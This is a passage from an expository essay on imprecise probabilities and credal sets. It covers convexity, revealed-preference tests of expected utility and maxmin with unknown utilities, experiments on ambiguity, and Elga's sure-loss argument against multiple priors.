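Kyburg and Pittarelli reply that we may know the compromises are wrong. Suppose a manufacturer makes a die that favours either 1 or 2. The favoured number has probability 3/12, the other has 1/12, and the remaining four numbers have 1/6 each. The average of the two possibilities is a fair die, which we know this die is not. They accept that odds in between might be reasonable for a single bet, but in a long series of bets only the odds at one of the two extremes will break even.

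Their second example concerns a coin. An agent thinks that the tosses are independent and that the probability of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5. For two tosses, the average of the two extreme priors gives two heads a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails a probability of 0.17. If the agent sets prices by this average, an opponent can sell the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buy one for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. When heads has probability p, the agent's expected gain is

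250p² − 150p + 12.5.

This is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and negative in between, with an expected loss of $10 at p = 0.3. The agent loses money only on heads followed by tails, so it isn't a sure loss.

The example is a good argument against setting all prices by the average, but a weaker one against convexity. The agent's original set contains the priors with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, under which the two bets together are worth the same as doing nothing. E-admissibility therefore lets the agent take both bets even if the set doesn't contain the average. This must be so because a choice between two options can't distinguish a set from its convex hull.

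The psychologist Duncan Luce raised the objection about independence in the 1970s, as Levi (2007) recalls in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*. Levi answers that when probabilities are indeterminate, we can ask only whether one event is relevant to another. On this approach, the weather is irrelevant if learning about it leaves the set of probabilities for an allergy unchanged. The doctor's convex set passes this test because the probability of an allergy ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 both before the report and after a report of sunshine or of cloud. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* contrasts several definitions, including a stricter one that requires the events to be independent under every prior in the set. This stricter definition is the one that conflicts with convexity.

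Levi's answer helps if the doctor can decide in stages. Suppose the doctor can choose T₁ or T₂ now, or pay 0.01 for the report and choose afterwards. Both treatments will still be acceptable after the report, whatever the weather, so the report wouldn't help the doctor choose between them. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that the rules they endorse for sequential decisions forbid buying the report, whether or not the credal set is convex, and they believe Levi endorses such rules too. Their objection therefore applies only when the doctor must commit to a complete plan in advance.

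In that case, one could defend T₃ by supposing that one expert is right but we don't know which. Sunshine would then be evidence for expert 2, who expected it, and therefore evidence of an allergy. But Levi denies that the priors in a credal set are rival hypotheses, so he can't use this defence. Seidenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that he sees their example differently. In 2007 Levi still endorsed convexity but left his reply to their objections for another occasion.

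Kyburg and Pittarelli sensibly suggest judging such cases by asking why the experts' numbers imply independence. If the independence is accidental, losing it does no harm. But if both experts know that the weather can't affect an allergy, a compromise that contradicts them discards that knowledge. That seems a good reason to allow non-convex sets, at least when the agreement rests on knowledge about causes.

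### Probability bounds from a finite record

Identifying a credal set exactly takes infinitely many menus. From a finite record of choices, we can find P*, the largest set that agrees with the record, and the range of probabilities it allows for an event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the ends of this range the lower and upper envelopes.

Since P* is a union of convex pieces, we can find the range with linear programs. For each non-empty piece, one program minimises the probability of the event and another maximises it. Both programs use ≥ in place of the strict inequalities. The lowest minimum and the highest maximum are the bounds for P*, although P* may not contain priors that reach them.

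In the three-state example from Decadt and colleagues, the rejections require p₁ > p₃, p₂ > 0.1 and p₃ > 0.1, and also either p₃ < 0.3 or p₂ < 0.2. The programs give these ranges:

| | Piece with p₃ < 0.3 | Piece with p₂ < 0.2 | P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| State 2 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
| State 3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.45 | 0.1 to 0.45 |

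Each bound has a certificate. For example, selling a ticket on state 3 for 0.45 gives (0.45, 0.45, −0.55). This equals half of (1, 0, −1) plus a twentieth of (−1, 9, −1), and the agent's rejections imply that both vectors have positive expected value. The sale therefore has positive expected value too, so the probability of state 3 is below 0.45.

The agent's own range may be much narrower than that of P*, but acceptances limit how narrow it can be. For the bettor who rejected g only when f had a bonus of 0.3, every prior in the set has p₂ above 0.35, and the acceptances require one prior with p₂ at most 0.475 and another with p₂ at least 0.5. So the lower end of the bettor's range is between 0.35 and 0.475, and the upper end is between 0.5 and 1.

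More menus can narrow these limits quickly. A bettor rejects a sure payment of c in favour of f exactly when every prior in the set has p₂ above c. We can therefore locate the lower end of the range of p₂ to within 0.001 with ten choices between f and a sure payment, each halving the interval that contains it. We can locate the upper end with another ten.

We need menus with three options to find out whether the range has gaps. Suppose the bettor can buy a ticket on player 2 for 0.55, sell one for 0.45, or do nothing. Doing nothing is acceptable exactly when the credal set contains a prior with p₂ between 0.45 and 0.55. With 100 such menus, each covering an interval of 0.01, we could find which parts of the range from 0 to 1 contain priors from the bettor's set. With three states, the priors form a triangle, and the same precision would take about 10,000 menus.

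A finite record can therefore prove that a credal set isn't convex. If the bettor has a prior with p₂ below 0.45 and another with p₂ above 0.55, but rejects doing nothing on that menu, the set has a gap between those priors. No finite record can prove that a set is convex, because if any credal set explains the record, so does some finite set of at least two priors, which is never convex.

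## What if the utilities are not known?

Records of real choices usually list amounts of money, not how much the agent values each amount. A portfolio that pays x₁, …, xₙ in the n states has expected utility p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). If we know neither the prior p nor the utility function u, every term is a product of two unknowns.

Suppose a bettor is indifferent between a ticket that pays $50 if player 1 wins and a sure payment with a utility of 0.16. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the probability that player 1 wins times the utility of $50 must be 0.16. The probability and utility could be 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.2. But the average of these two solutions, 0.5 and 0.5, gives a product of 0.25. The solutions therefore don't form a convex set, so we can't apply linear programming or Farkas' lemma directly.

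### Letting utility differ between states

We can treat the probability of state s times the utility of receiving x in that state as a single unknown, vₛ(x). If utility may differ freely from state to state, these unknowns have no further connection with one another, and every comparison of two portfolios is linear in them.

This test can still fail. In another version of Ellsberg's problem, people bet only on the urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Many would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With R, B and Y for the colours, these preferences require

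- v_R(100) + v_B(0) + v_Y(0) > v_R(0) + v_B(100) + v_Y(0)
- v_R(0) + v_B(100) + v_Y(100) > v_R(100) + v_B(0) + v_Y(100).

Adding the two inequalities gives the same six terms on both sides, so the sum is a certificate that no solution exists. The preferences therefore conflict with expected utility even if the value of $100 depends on which colour comes up.

The disadvantage of this method is that it gives no information about the prior. If some numbers vₛ(x) fit the choices, we can pick any prior that gives every state a positive probability and divide vₛ(x) by the probability of s to get the utilities. To learn about the prior, we have to assume that money has the same utility in every state, an assumption that Seidenfeld and colleagues' axioms support only approximately.

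### Purchases at market prices

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found a linear test that keeps this assumption. Their agent has a budget and buys money for each state at a given price. If the price for state 1 is 3, the agent pays 3 for each unit of money to be received if state 1 obtains. The record lists several such purchases, each with its own prices. The test determines whether one prior and one utility function make every purchase the best the agent could afford. They require the prior to give every state a positive probability and assume that the agent is risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit of money never adds more utility than the one before it.

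Let qₛ be the price of money in state s, and let u′ be marginal utility, the slope of u. One more unit in state s adds about pₛu′(xₛ) to expected utility and costs qₛ. If the gain per unit of cost were higher in one state than in another, the agent could do better by moving money to that state. At the best portfolio, therefore,

pₛu′(xₛ) = λqₛ in every state s,

where λ is the value of extra money in the budget. This is the first-order condition. (It needs small adjustments when the agent buys nothing for some state or when u has a kink.)

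The condition has three unknowns: the probability, the marginal utility and λ. Since all of them are positive and appear only in products, taking logarithms turns the condition into a linear equation. For every amount i in the record, let q(i) be its price, v(i) its marginal utility, p(i) the probability of its state and λ(i) the value of money in its purchase. The test then asks whether these conditions have a solution:

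- log p(i) + log v(i) = log λ(i) + log q(i) for every amount i
- log v(i) ≤ log v(j) whenever amount i is larger than amount j.

The second condition expresses risk aversion. Any solution gives the slopes of a suitable utility function, and because the agent is risk-averse, a purchase that satisfies the first-order condition is the best one in its budget. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, which isn't a linear condition on their logarithms, so we solve the system without it, then divide the probabilities by their sum and multiply the marginal utilities by that sum.

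If the system has no solution, a theorem like Farkas' lemma supplies non-negative weights on the comparisons between larger and smaller amounts. In the weighted sum, the unknown probabilities and values of λ must cancel, which leaves only prices. As with Scott's condition for comparisons of events, the weights can be whole numbers, so we can replace them by repeating comparisons. This gives an axiom that mentions neither probabilities nor utilities:

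**Take any list of pairs of amounts in which the first amount is larger than the second. If every state and every purchase appears as often among the larger amounts as among the smaller ones, the prices of the larger amounts must have a product no greater than that of the prices of the smaller amounts.**

Echenique and Saito prove that a record of purchases fits expected utility with risk aversion exactly when it satisfies this axiom. The axiom covers lists of every length, but a linear program can check all of them at once in polynomial time. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) explains the axiom by noting that a risk-averse agent who buys more for one state than for another must think the first state more likely or face a lower price for it.

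### Two states and two purchases

Echenique and Saito give an example that fails the test.

| | Price, state 1 | Price, state 2 | Amount, state 1 | Amount, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Purchase 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In purchase 1, the first-order conditions require p₁u′(2) / p₂u′(1) = 3/2. Risk aversion makes u′(2) no greater than u′(1), so p₁/p₂ must be at least 3/2. The agent bought more for state 1 even though it was more expensive, so the agent must consider state 1 more likely. In purchase 2, the conditions require p₁u′(3) / p₂u′(4) = 1. Since u′(3) is at least u′(4), p₁/p₂ must be at most 1, so no prior is consistent with both purchases.

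The certificate consists of the pairs 2 > 1 from purchase 1 and 4 > 3 from purchase 2. Each state and each purchase appears once among the larger amounts and once among the smaller ones. The product of the prices is 3 × 1 = 3 for the larger amounts and 2 × 1 = 2 for the smaller ones. The first product exceeds the second, which violates the axiom.

If the prices in purchase 2 had been 2 and 1, that purchase would have required p₁/p₂ to be at most 2. The record would then fit every prior with p₁ between 0.6 and 2/3. So when a record passes, the test can also put limits on the probabilities, even though the utilities are unknown.

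The original record does fit utilities that depend on the state. For example, marginal utility in state 1 can be 3 at an amount of 2 and 1 at an amount of 3. In state 2, it can be 2 at an amount of 1 and 1 at an amount of 4. Echenique and Saito show that the axiom for this weaker theory compares amounts only within the same state. Here purchase 2 has the larger amount in both states, so no list of such comparisons can balance the two purchases.

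With two states and two purchases, there is only one other way to fail. Suppose an agent buys (2, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (8, 0) at prices (1, 1). Money in state 1 becomes more expensive relative to money in state 2, yet the agent switches towards it. No prior makes these purchases consistent with risk-averse expected utility, even if utility depends on the state. But Echenique and Saito construct a risk-averse agent who makes these purchases and is probabilistically sophisticated. Such an agent has a prior and cares only about how likely each amount of money is, but need not rank portfolios by expected utility. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the agent has no prior.

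### Worst-case expected utility

If each purchase may rest on a different prior, as E-admissibility allows, no purchases that use up the budget can refute the model. Suppose utility is the amount of money. At prices of 3 and 2, the prior (0.6, 0.4) gives each portfolio an expected utility of one fifth of its cost, so all portfolios that use up the budget are equally good. For any other prices, a prior proportional to them has the same effect.

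Gamma-maximin, which economists call maxmin expected utility, does restrict purchases, because the agent has to judge every portfolio by its lowest expected utility over the same credal set. *Testing theories of financial decision making* (Chambers, Echenique and Saito, 2016) gives a test for this rule when there are two states and the agent is risk-averse.

With two states, only the lowest and highest values of the odds p₁/p₂ in the credal set matter. The worst prior has the lowest odds if a portfolio pays more in state 1 and the highest odds if it pays more in state 2, so the amounts determine which odds belong in each first-order condition. If the two amounts are equal, any odds from the lowest to the highest will do. The logarithmic system now has two unknown odds instead of one, and it needs one more linear condition, that the lowest odds are no greater than the highest.

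This extra freedom doesn't help with the first example. Purchase 1 pays more in state 1, so the lowest odds must be at least 3/2, and purchase 2 pays more in state 2, so the highest odds must be at most 1. No set of priors meets both conditions. Echenique and Saito prove that with two states and two purchases, expected utility can explain every record that maxmin expected utility can.

Four purchases are enough to separate the two theories:

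| | Prices | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase A | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Purchase B | (2, 1) | (4, 5) |
| Purchase C | (1, 2) | (6, 1) |
| Purchase D | (2, 1) | (1, 6) |

An agent whose utility equals the amount of money received, and who considers every p₁ from 1/3 to 2/3, could make all these purchases. For portfolios that pay at least as much in state 1 as in state 2, the lowest expected utility is (x₁ + 2x₂)/3, which is a third of their cost at prices (1, 2). Purchases A and C are therefore among the best at those prices. The same reasoning with the states reversed applies to B and D.

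No risk-averse agent with a single prior could make all four purchases. Let r be the odds p₁/p₂. Purchase A requires u′(3) to be 1/(2r) times u′(2), and purchase B requires u′(5) to be r/2 times u′(4). The product of these ratios is 1/4 whatever r is, so risk aversion implies that marginal utility at 6 is at most a quarter of its value at 1. Purchase C then requires r to be at least 2, while purchase D requires it to be at most 1/2.

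With three or more states, the order of the amounts no longer determines which prior in the credal set is worst. Echenique notes that Chambers and colleagues have results here only for risk-neutral agents.

### Replacing budgets by grids

Some people like risk, at least over some range. A traveller who needs 10 for the fare home may gain more from the tenth unit of money than from the ninth. A purchase that satisfies the first-order condition may then be far from the best one, so we would have to compare it with the infinitely many other portfolios the traveller could afford.

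Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020), in *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, solve this problem with a finite grid. The grid contains every portfolio whose amount for each state is either 0 or an amount that the agent bought for some state in one of the purchases. For a given prior, the test is whether there are utilities, increasing with the amount, that make each purchase at least as good as every portfolio on the grid that the agent could afford, and strictly better than those that would have left money over. The unknowns are finitely many utilities, and the inequalities are linear in them.

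If the purchases pass on the grid, they also pass on the full budgets. We can choose a utility that is almost flat after each grid amount and rises steeply just before the next. A portfolio off the grid is then worth barely more than the one we get by rounding its amounts down to the grid. The rounded portfolio costs less than the budget, so it is strictly worse than the agent's purchase, and the value lost in rounding is too small to make up the difference.

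Echenique and Saito have an example in which risk aversion matters. An agent buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), then (10, 1) at prices (1.1, 2). The relative price of money in state 1 has risen, but the agent buys more of it and less for state 2, so the test for risk-averse agents fails. On the grid with the amounts 0, 1, 2 and 10, only two comparisons matter:

- At the first prices, (2, 1) costs 4 out of a budget of 5, so it must be worse than (1, 2). This requires state 2 to be more likely than state 1.
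- At the second prices, (2, 2) costs 6.2 out of a budget of 13, so it must be worse than (10, 1). This is true if 10 has a high enough utility.

So the record fits any prior that gives state 2 a probability above 0.5 and below 1.

If we don't know the prior, products of unknowns appear again. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, therefore consider the grid method hard to use for subjective probabilities, though efficient for known ones. When only one probability is unknown, we can repeat the test for many values of it. The logarithmic test finds the prior but requires risk aversion, while the grid method allows any attitude to risk but must be given a prior.

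### Measuring how badly a record fails

When the utilities are known, one can measure inconsistency by the total expected utility the agent gave up. Unknown utilities have no fixed scale, so economists measure inconsistency in terms of budgets or prices instead.

The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. We shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size and check whether each purchase can be at least as good as everything in the smaller budget. The index is the largest e for which this holds. For example, suppose an agent buys (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each purchase costs 9, but each time the agent could have bought the other portfolio for 6. No increasing utility function explains both choices. The contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 6, so the index is 6/9, or about 0.67. The usual interpretation is that the agent may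 be wasting up to a third of the budget. Polisson and colleagues show how to calculate such an index for expected utility and other theories.

Echenique and colleagues suppose that the agent misperceives prices, and measure the distance from expected utility by the smallest distortion of relative prices that would make the purchases fit it. This measure suits the logarithmic test. In the first example, money in state 1 costs 1.5 times as much as money in state 2 in purchase 1, while the two cost the same in purchase 2. Distorting relative prices by a factor of 1.5 removes this difference and makes the record fit, so its distance from expected utility is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

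This measure depends on which amounts are larger, but not on how much larger they are. The distance would still be 0.5 if purchase 1 were (1.01, 1) instead of (2, 1), although the agent would then have treated the two states almost equally.

### Experiments

Echenique and colleagues asked people to buy portfolios at varying prices without telling them the probabilities of the states. In some tasks the states depended on balls drawn from urns, and in others on simulated stock prices. One group was undergraduates in a laboratory, and another was American adults from an internet panel.

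Most people in both groups made purchases that some utility function could explain, and most also satisfied a necessary condition for probabilistic sophistication. But the vast majority failed the test for expected utility with risk aversion. They tended to buy less when prices rose, as the theory predicts, but not consistently enough to pass. Allowing for mistakes did not reconcile their choices with the theory.

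Only one person in the sample made choices that fit maxmin expected utility but not expected utility. The participants also answered questions like Ellsberg's, and their answers were unrelated to how far their purchases were from expected utility. This suggests that an aversion to unknown probabilities wasn't the main reason people failed the tests. But both tests assume risk aversion, so some people may have failed because they liked taking risks.

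The grid method avoids that assumption. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied it to an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices. There were three states, and the participants knew only that state 2 had probability 1/3. In each round they divided a budget among the states at randomly selected prices, and one randomly chosen round determined their payment. Since nothing distinguished states 1 and 3, Dembo and colleagues use the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in their main tests. They report that other priors don't materially improve the results.

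Ellsberg's pattern can also arise in this setting. Suppose state 2 has a probability of 1/3, and someone buys (2, 3, 1) at prices (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1). In the first purchase, swapping the amounts for states 1 and 2 would have cost 10 instead of 11. If the buyer thought state 1 was at least as likely as state 2, the swap would have been at least as good, so the buyer must think state 1 has a probability below 1/3. By the same argument, the second purchase implies that the buyer thinks state 3 has a probability below 1/3. But these two probabilities must add up to 2/3. The purchases are still consistent with some utility function over portfolios, because the buyer could not have afforded either portfolio when buying the other.

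Only 20 of the 154 people (13%) made choices that some increasing utility function could explain perfectly, and nobody's choices fit expected utility perfectly. Dembo and colleagues therefore calculate cost-efficiency scores for several theories. The weakest theory that allows for several priors requires only that people treat states 1 and 3 alike and respect the known probabilities. For example, they must prefer (5, 1, 5) to (1, 5, 1), because the first portfolio pays 5 with probability 2/3 and the second pays 5 with probability 1/3.

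A more specific theory values a portfolio at

⅓u(x₂) + ⅔[αu(smaller) + (1 − α)u(larger)],

where "smaller" and "larger" refer to the amounts in states 1 and 3. If α is 1/2, this is expected utility with the even prior, and if α is higher, the person is averse to unknown probabilities. For a given α the weights are known, so the grid method works. But even a precise value of α wouldn't reveal the credal set. An α of 3/4 could belong to someone who follows maxmin expected utility and considers probabilities from 1/6 to 1/2 for state 1. It could also belong to someone who considers every probability from 0 to 2/3 but gives the best case a weight of 1/4.

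| Theory | People with a score above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Any theory with several priors that meets the two requirements | 68.2% |
| Even prior, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
| Weighted formula with the best α | 39.6% |
| Expected utility with the even prior | 28.6% |

Participants differed widely. One divided spending equally between the three states, which maximizes expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, and scored 0.991 for expected utility. Another bought nearly equal amounts for the two states with unknown probabilities, whatever their prices, and scored 0.660 for expected utility but 0.852 for the weighted formula. The weighted formula gave the better score for 42.9% of participants, and the even prior without expected utility did so for 44.8%. The best values of α clustered just above 1/2, so the typical aversion to unknown probabilities was mild.

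A short record of purchases can pass easily, and a single purchase always fits expected utility under some prior. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a consumer who passes after ten purchases to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. A perfect score over 50 varied budgets, by contrast, is very hard to get, so pass rates from experiments with different numbers of budgets aren't directly comparable.

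Dembo and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing their results with those of an almost identical experiment, in which 168 people knew that all three states had a probability of 1/3. The scores for expected utility were very similar in the two experiments. Theories with several priors can improve more on expected utility when some probabilities are unknown, but people depart from expected utility about as much when they know all of them.

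## Is an agent irrational if its choices fail the test?

When no single prior explains an agent's picks, a certificate lists exchanges the agent has accepted that, with suitable weights, add up to a loss in every state. This can look like proof of irrationality. An agent who takes (1, −2) over (0, 0), and on another occasion takes (−2, 1) over (0, 0), seems to have chosen a total of (−1, −1), a loss it could have avoided by doing nothing.

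The argument assumes that the utilities of separate gambles add up and that the agent really faces all the decisions. It also assumes the package principle, under which accepting each of several exchanges commits the agent to accepting them all together. This principle matters most for agents with several priors.

### When utilities don't add up

Suppose a bettor needs most of their money for rent. Losing $20 would lower their utility by 2, while winning $30 would raise it by only 1. A bet that wins $30 in state 1 and loses $20 in state 2 is then the option (1, −2), and the same bet with the states swapped is (−2, 1). These utilities add up to −1 in each state, but a bettor who takes both bets wins $10 whatever happens. The sum is wrong because each utility is correct only for a bettor who takes just one of the bets.

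Schick raised this problem in 1986, and *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025) lists it among the standard defences against arguments from sure loss. One can avoid it by letting a fair coin decide which of the two bets the bettor can have. The bettor then never holds both, so there are no bets to add together, and taking whichever bet comes up is still worse than declining. This version of the argument assumes only that the bettor values lotteries by their expected utility.

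### When nobody offers the bets

Most people will never meet an opponent who offers them exactly the bets in a certificate. In *Complete Class*, Demski therefore considers hypothetical money games a poor basis for rules about real decisions.

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, describe a common reply to this objection. According to this reply, the bets only illustrate an inconsistency the agent already has, because it judges the same decision differently when someone presents it differently. In our example, the agent would refuse (−1, −1) if offered it openly, but accepts it in two parts.

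Even if the bets are real, they may be a rare exception. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, points out that a tool can work badly in one situation and still be worth keeping because it works well in others. In an example from the 2025 lecture, a bookmaker sells two tickets for £1 each. One pays £3 if the tennis player Paolini wins, and the other pays £3 if she loses. Someone who declines both gives up a sure gain of £1. But suppose this person thinks the second ticket is as likely to be another bet on Paolini winning as a bet on her losing, and gives her an even chance of winning.

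The person is also very averse to risk. They value a gamble by taking its worst payoff and adding each step up to a better payoff, multiplied by the cube of the probability of getting at least that better payoff. One ticket is then worth −1 + 3 × (1/2)³ = −0.625, and buying every ticket is worth −2 + 3 × (3/4)³ + 3 × (1/4)³ = −0.6875. Declining every ticket is worth 0, and no other plan does better. By their own standards, this person is right to decline, even though they forgo a sure gain if the two tickets turn out to be on different results.

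### The package principle

Now suppose the agent actually makes each decision and the utilities are added together. If its credal set contains the priors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), E-admissibility lets it take (1, −2) and later (−2, 1), because each prior favours one of the gambles. Their sum is (−1, −1), which the agent would have to refuse as a single offer, because no prior makes a sure loss better than nothing. So an agent that takes both gambles violates the package principle.

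An agent with one prior satisfies the principle because expected utilities add up. An agent with several priors also satisfies it if they accept only exchanges that have a non-negative expected value under every prior in the credal set. The sum of two such exchanges also has a non-negative expected value under every prior, so the package can't lose in every state. But if the agent accepts any exchange that has a non-negative expected value under at least one prior, they can violate the principle, because the two exchanges may be acceptable under different priors and the package may have a negative expected value under both.

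The principle is therefore convincing for exchanges that the agent considers improvements. Someone who rejects (0, 0) in favour of (1, −2), and also in favour of (−2, 1), judges both gambles to be better than nothing, and no credal set can explain this. A pick is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the agent hasn't ruled the option out. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a machine that learns people's preferences from their choices. They prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to it, since the person may choose differently at different times.

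### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational agent has exactly one prior. Let H be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers an agent a bet, A, which loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. As soon as the agent has decided, the same person offers a second bet, B, which wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows all this in advance, values every dollar equally, and doesn't change its opinion about H between the bets.

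With a single prior, the agent takes A if the probability of H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always takes at least one bet. But if the credal set contains every probability from 0.1 to 0.8, E-admissibility lets the agent refuse A, which is a bad bet if the probability of H is 0.8, and then refuse B, which is a bad bet if the probability is 0.1. The agent loses no money by refusing both bets, but it gives up the $5 it would certainly have gained by taking both. In terms of exchanges, the refusals are (10, −15) and (−15, 10), which add up to (−5, −5).

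Elga considers it obvious that no rational agent would refuse both bets, and argues that every rule for acting on several priors either permits refusing both or has some other serious fault. For example, a rule that evaluates bets at the midpoint of the range, 0.45, values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. It is odd that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price.

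Elga originally claimed that Gamma-maximin could also permit refusing both bets, but withdrew the claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Suppose an agent who follows this rule can foresee its own choices. After taking A, it would also take B, because both bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. After refusing A, it would also refuse B, because B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50. At the start, the agent is therefore choosing between $5 and nothing, so it takes A. However, Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

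Foresight doesn't help agents who follow E-admissibility in the same way. If the probability of H is 0.8, refusing A raises the agent's expected gain by $5 whatever it later does about B. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that agents who can accurately predict their own beliefs and choices will take at least one bet if they follow Gamma-maximin, but may refuse both if they follow E-admissibility.

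Chandler also questions whether refusing both bets is irrational. The usual dominance principle forbids an agent to choose an option when another available option is better in every state. But Elga's agent never chooses between taking both bets and refusing both, because it decides about A first and then about B. Elga admits to having no further argument and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Chandler is right that the dominance principle doesn't settle the matter. Still, the agent knows about both bets in advance and could easily have secured $5, so it does seem to have made a mistake somewhere.

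### Plans and earlier picks

The agent can avoid this mistake by choosing a plan for both bets at the start.

| Plan | H true | H false | Best when the probability of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only A | −10 | 15 | at most 0.4 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Take only B | 15 | −10 | at least 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | never |

If we apply E-admissibility to the plans, it rules out refusing both and permits the other three. The agent then has to carry out the plan it chose.

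Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She is offered B in two situations, one where she has already refused A and one where she was never offered A. Taking B has the same consequences for her in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to take B in one and let her refuse it in the other. He argues that if breaking a plan doesn't bother Sally, there is no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors.

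An older argument by Peter Hammond rests on the same idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hammond proved in 1988 that people who don't maximise expected utility must be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist. Defenders of other theories answer either that such arguments don't apply to their theory or that violating the arguments' requirements does no harm.

Elga's reply shows that it is hard to explain why Sally must follow her plan, but it doesn't show that she has any reason to abandon it. She may either take or refuse B, so she has to decide somehow, and following the plan never requires her to choose something she considers worse. A plan is therefore a sensible way to choose between permissible options, even if rationality doesn't require it.

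Another proposal lets each choice narrow the credal set. After refusing A, the agent drops every prior under which refusing A wasn't best. This leaves the probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, so the agent has to take B. Elga objects that choices would then change beliefs without any evidence. Someone unsure whether it will rain could become confident that it will just by putting on a poncho, or that it won't by putting on a suede jacket.

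Lennertz's *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* develops a proposal by Sarah Moss that seems to avoid this objection. The agent keeps its imprecise beliefs but identifies with one precise probability when it must decide. This looks more promising than narrowing the credal set, because one can act on an assumption without believing it. Sud (2014) notes that most replies dispute one of Elga's conditions on an acceptable decision rule, and argues instead that some rule can meet them all.

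### Permission is not endorsement

Levi accepts that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Elga quotes a 1985 passage in which Levi denies that the agent must use the same prior in two different decisions. On this view, the agent can refuse A under one permissible prior without committing to use that prior for B.

Pettigrew's lecture attributes to Seidenfeld the related defence that a rule permitting a sure loss isn't as bad as one requiring it. An agent who follows E-admissibility can always avoid the loss by using one prior throughout. By contrast, an agent who considers only the worst possible payoff has to decline both of the bookmaker's tickets on Paolini's match, although together they guarantee a profit. The lecture traces another defence to David Christensen, that a person's earlier and later selves may each choose reasonably even if together they lose money.

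Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, and that people with several priors can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. This seems right for decisions that the agent couldn't have foreseen together. But if the agent did foresee them, it has only a weak excuse in saying that its rule permits each refusal, because the same rule forbids the plan of refusing both.

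### Choosing how to choose

Pettigrew and colleagues give an argument that doesn't need a sequence of decisions. Suppose an agent will face only one menu but doesn't yet know which. It can use its own decision rule to choose a picking strategy, which specifies one option from each possible menu.

Suppose first that the agent learns nothing about the state from finding out which menu it faces. Then, as with the plans in the test for a single prior, a strategy is best under a prior exactly when its pick from each menu with positive probability is best in that menu under that prior. So a strategy is E-admissible only if a single prior in the credal set explains all its picks from those menus.

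Suppose again that a fair coin decides whether the agent is offered (1, −2) or (−2, 1), and the agent can decline either offer. The table gives the expected payoff of each strategy in each state.

| Strategy | State 1 | State 2 | Best when p₁ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only (1, −2) | 0.5 | −1 | at least 2/3 |
| Take only (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.5 | at most 1/3 |
| Decline either | 0 | 0 | from 1/3 to 2/3 |
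| Take either | −0.5 | −0.5 | never |

An agent whose credal set includes (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) may take either gamble when it faces that gamble alone, but it may not choose the strategy of taking whichever one it faces. Pettigrew and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which also covers infinitely many menus and agents who are unsure how likely each menu is. They extend it to menus that carry information about the state, where a single prior over states and menus, updated on the menu the agent faces, has to explain every pick.

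Tossing a coin between acceptable options doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Pettigrew's lecture, someone will have the chance to buy a ticket that pays £10 if Paolini wins, at a price they don't yet know. Suppose every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and the person's probabilities for a win range from 0.25 to 0.75. At any price between £2.50 and £7.50, both buying and declining are E-admissible. If they toss a coin at these prices, their expected value is about 31 pence lower under every prior in the range than if they buy only when the price is below £5. The coin toss is therefore impermissible as a strategy under maximality too.

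Gamma-maximin has a more serious problem, because it can reject every strategy that agrees with its own choices. Pettigrew and colleagues show this with Ellsberg's urn, in which a third of the balls are red. Suppose utility equals the amount of money in pounds.

| Menu | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet on red | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | Bet on black, plus 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
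| 2 | Bet on red or yellow, plus 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 4.33 |
| 2 | Bet on black or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

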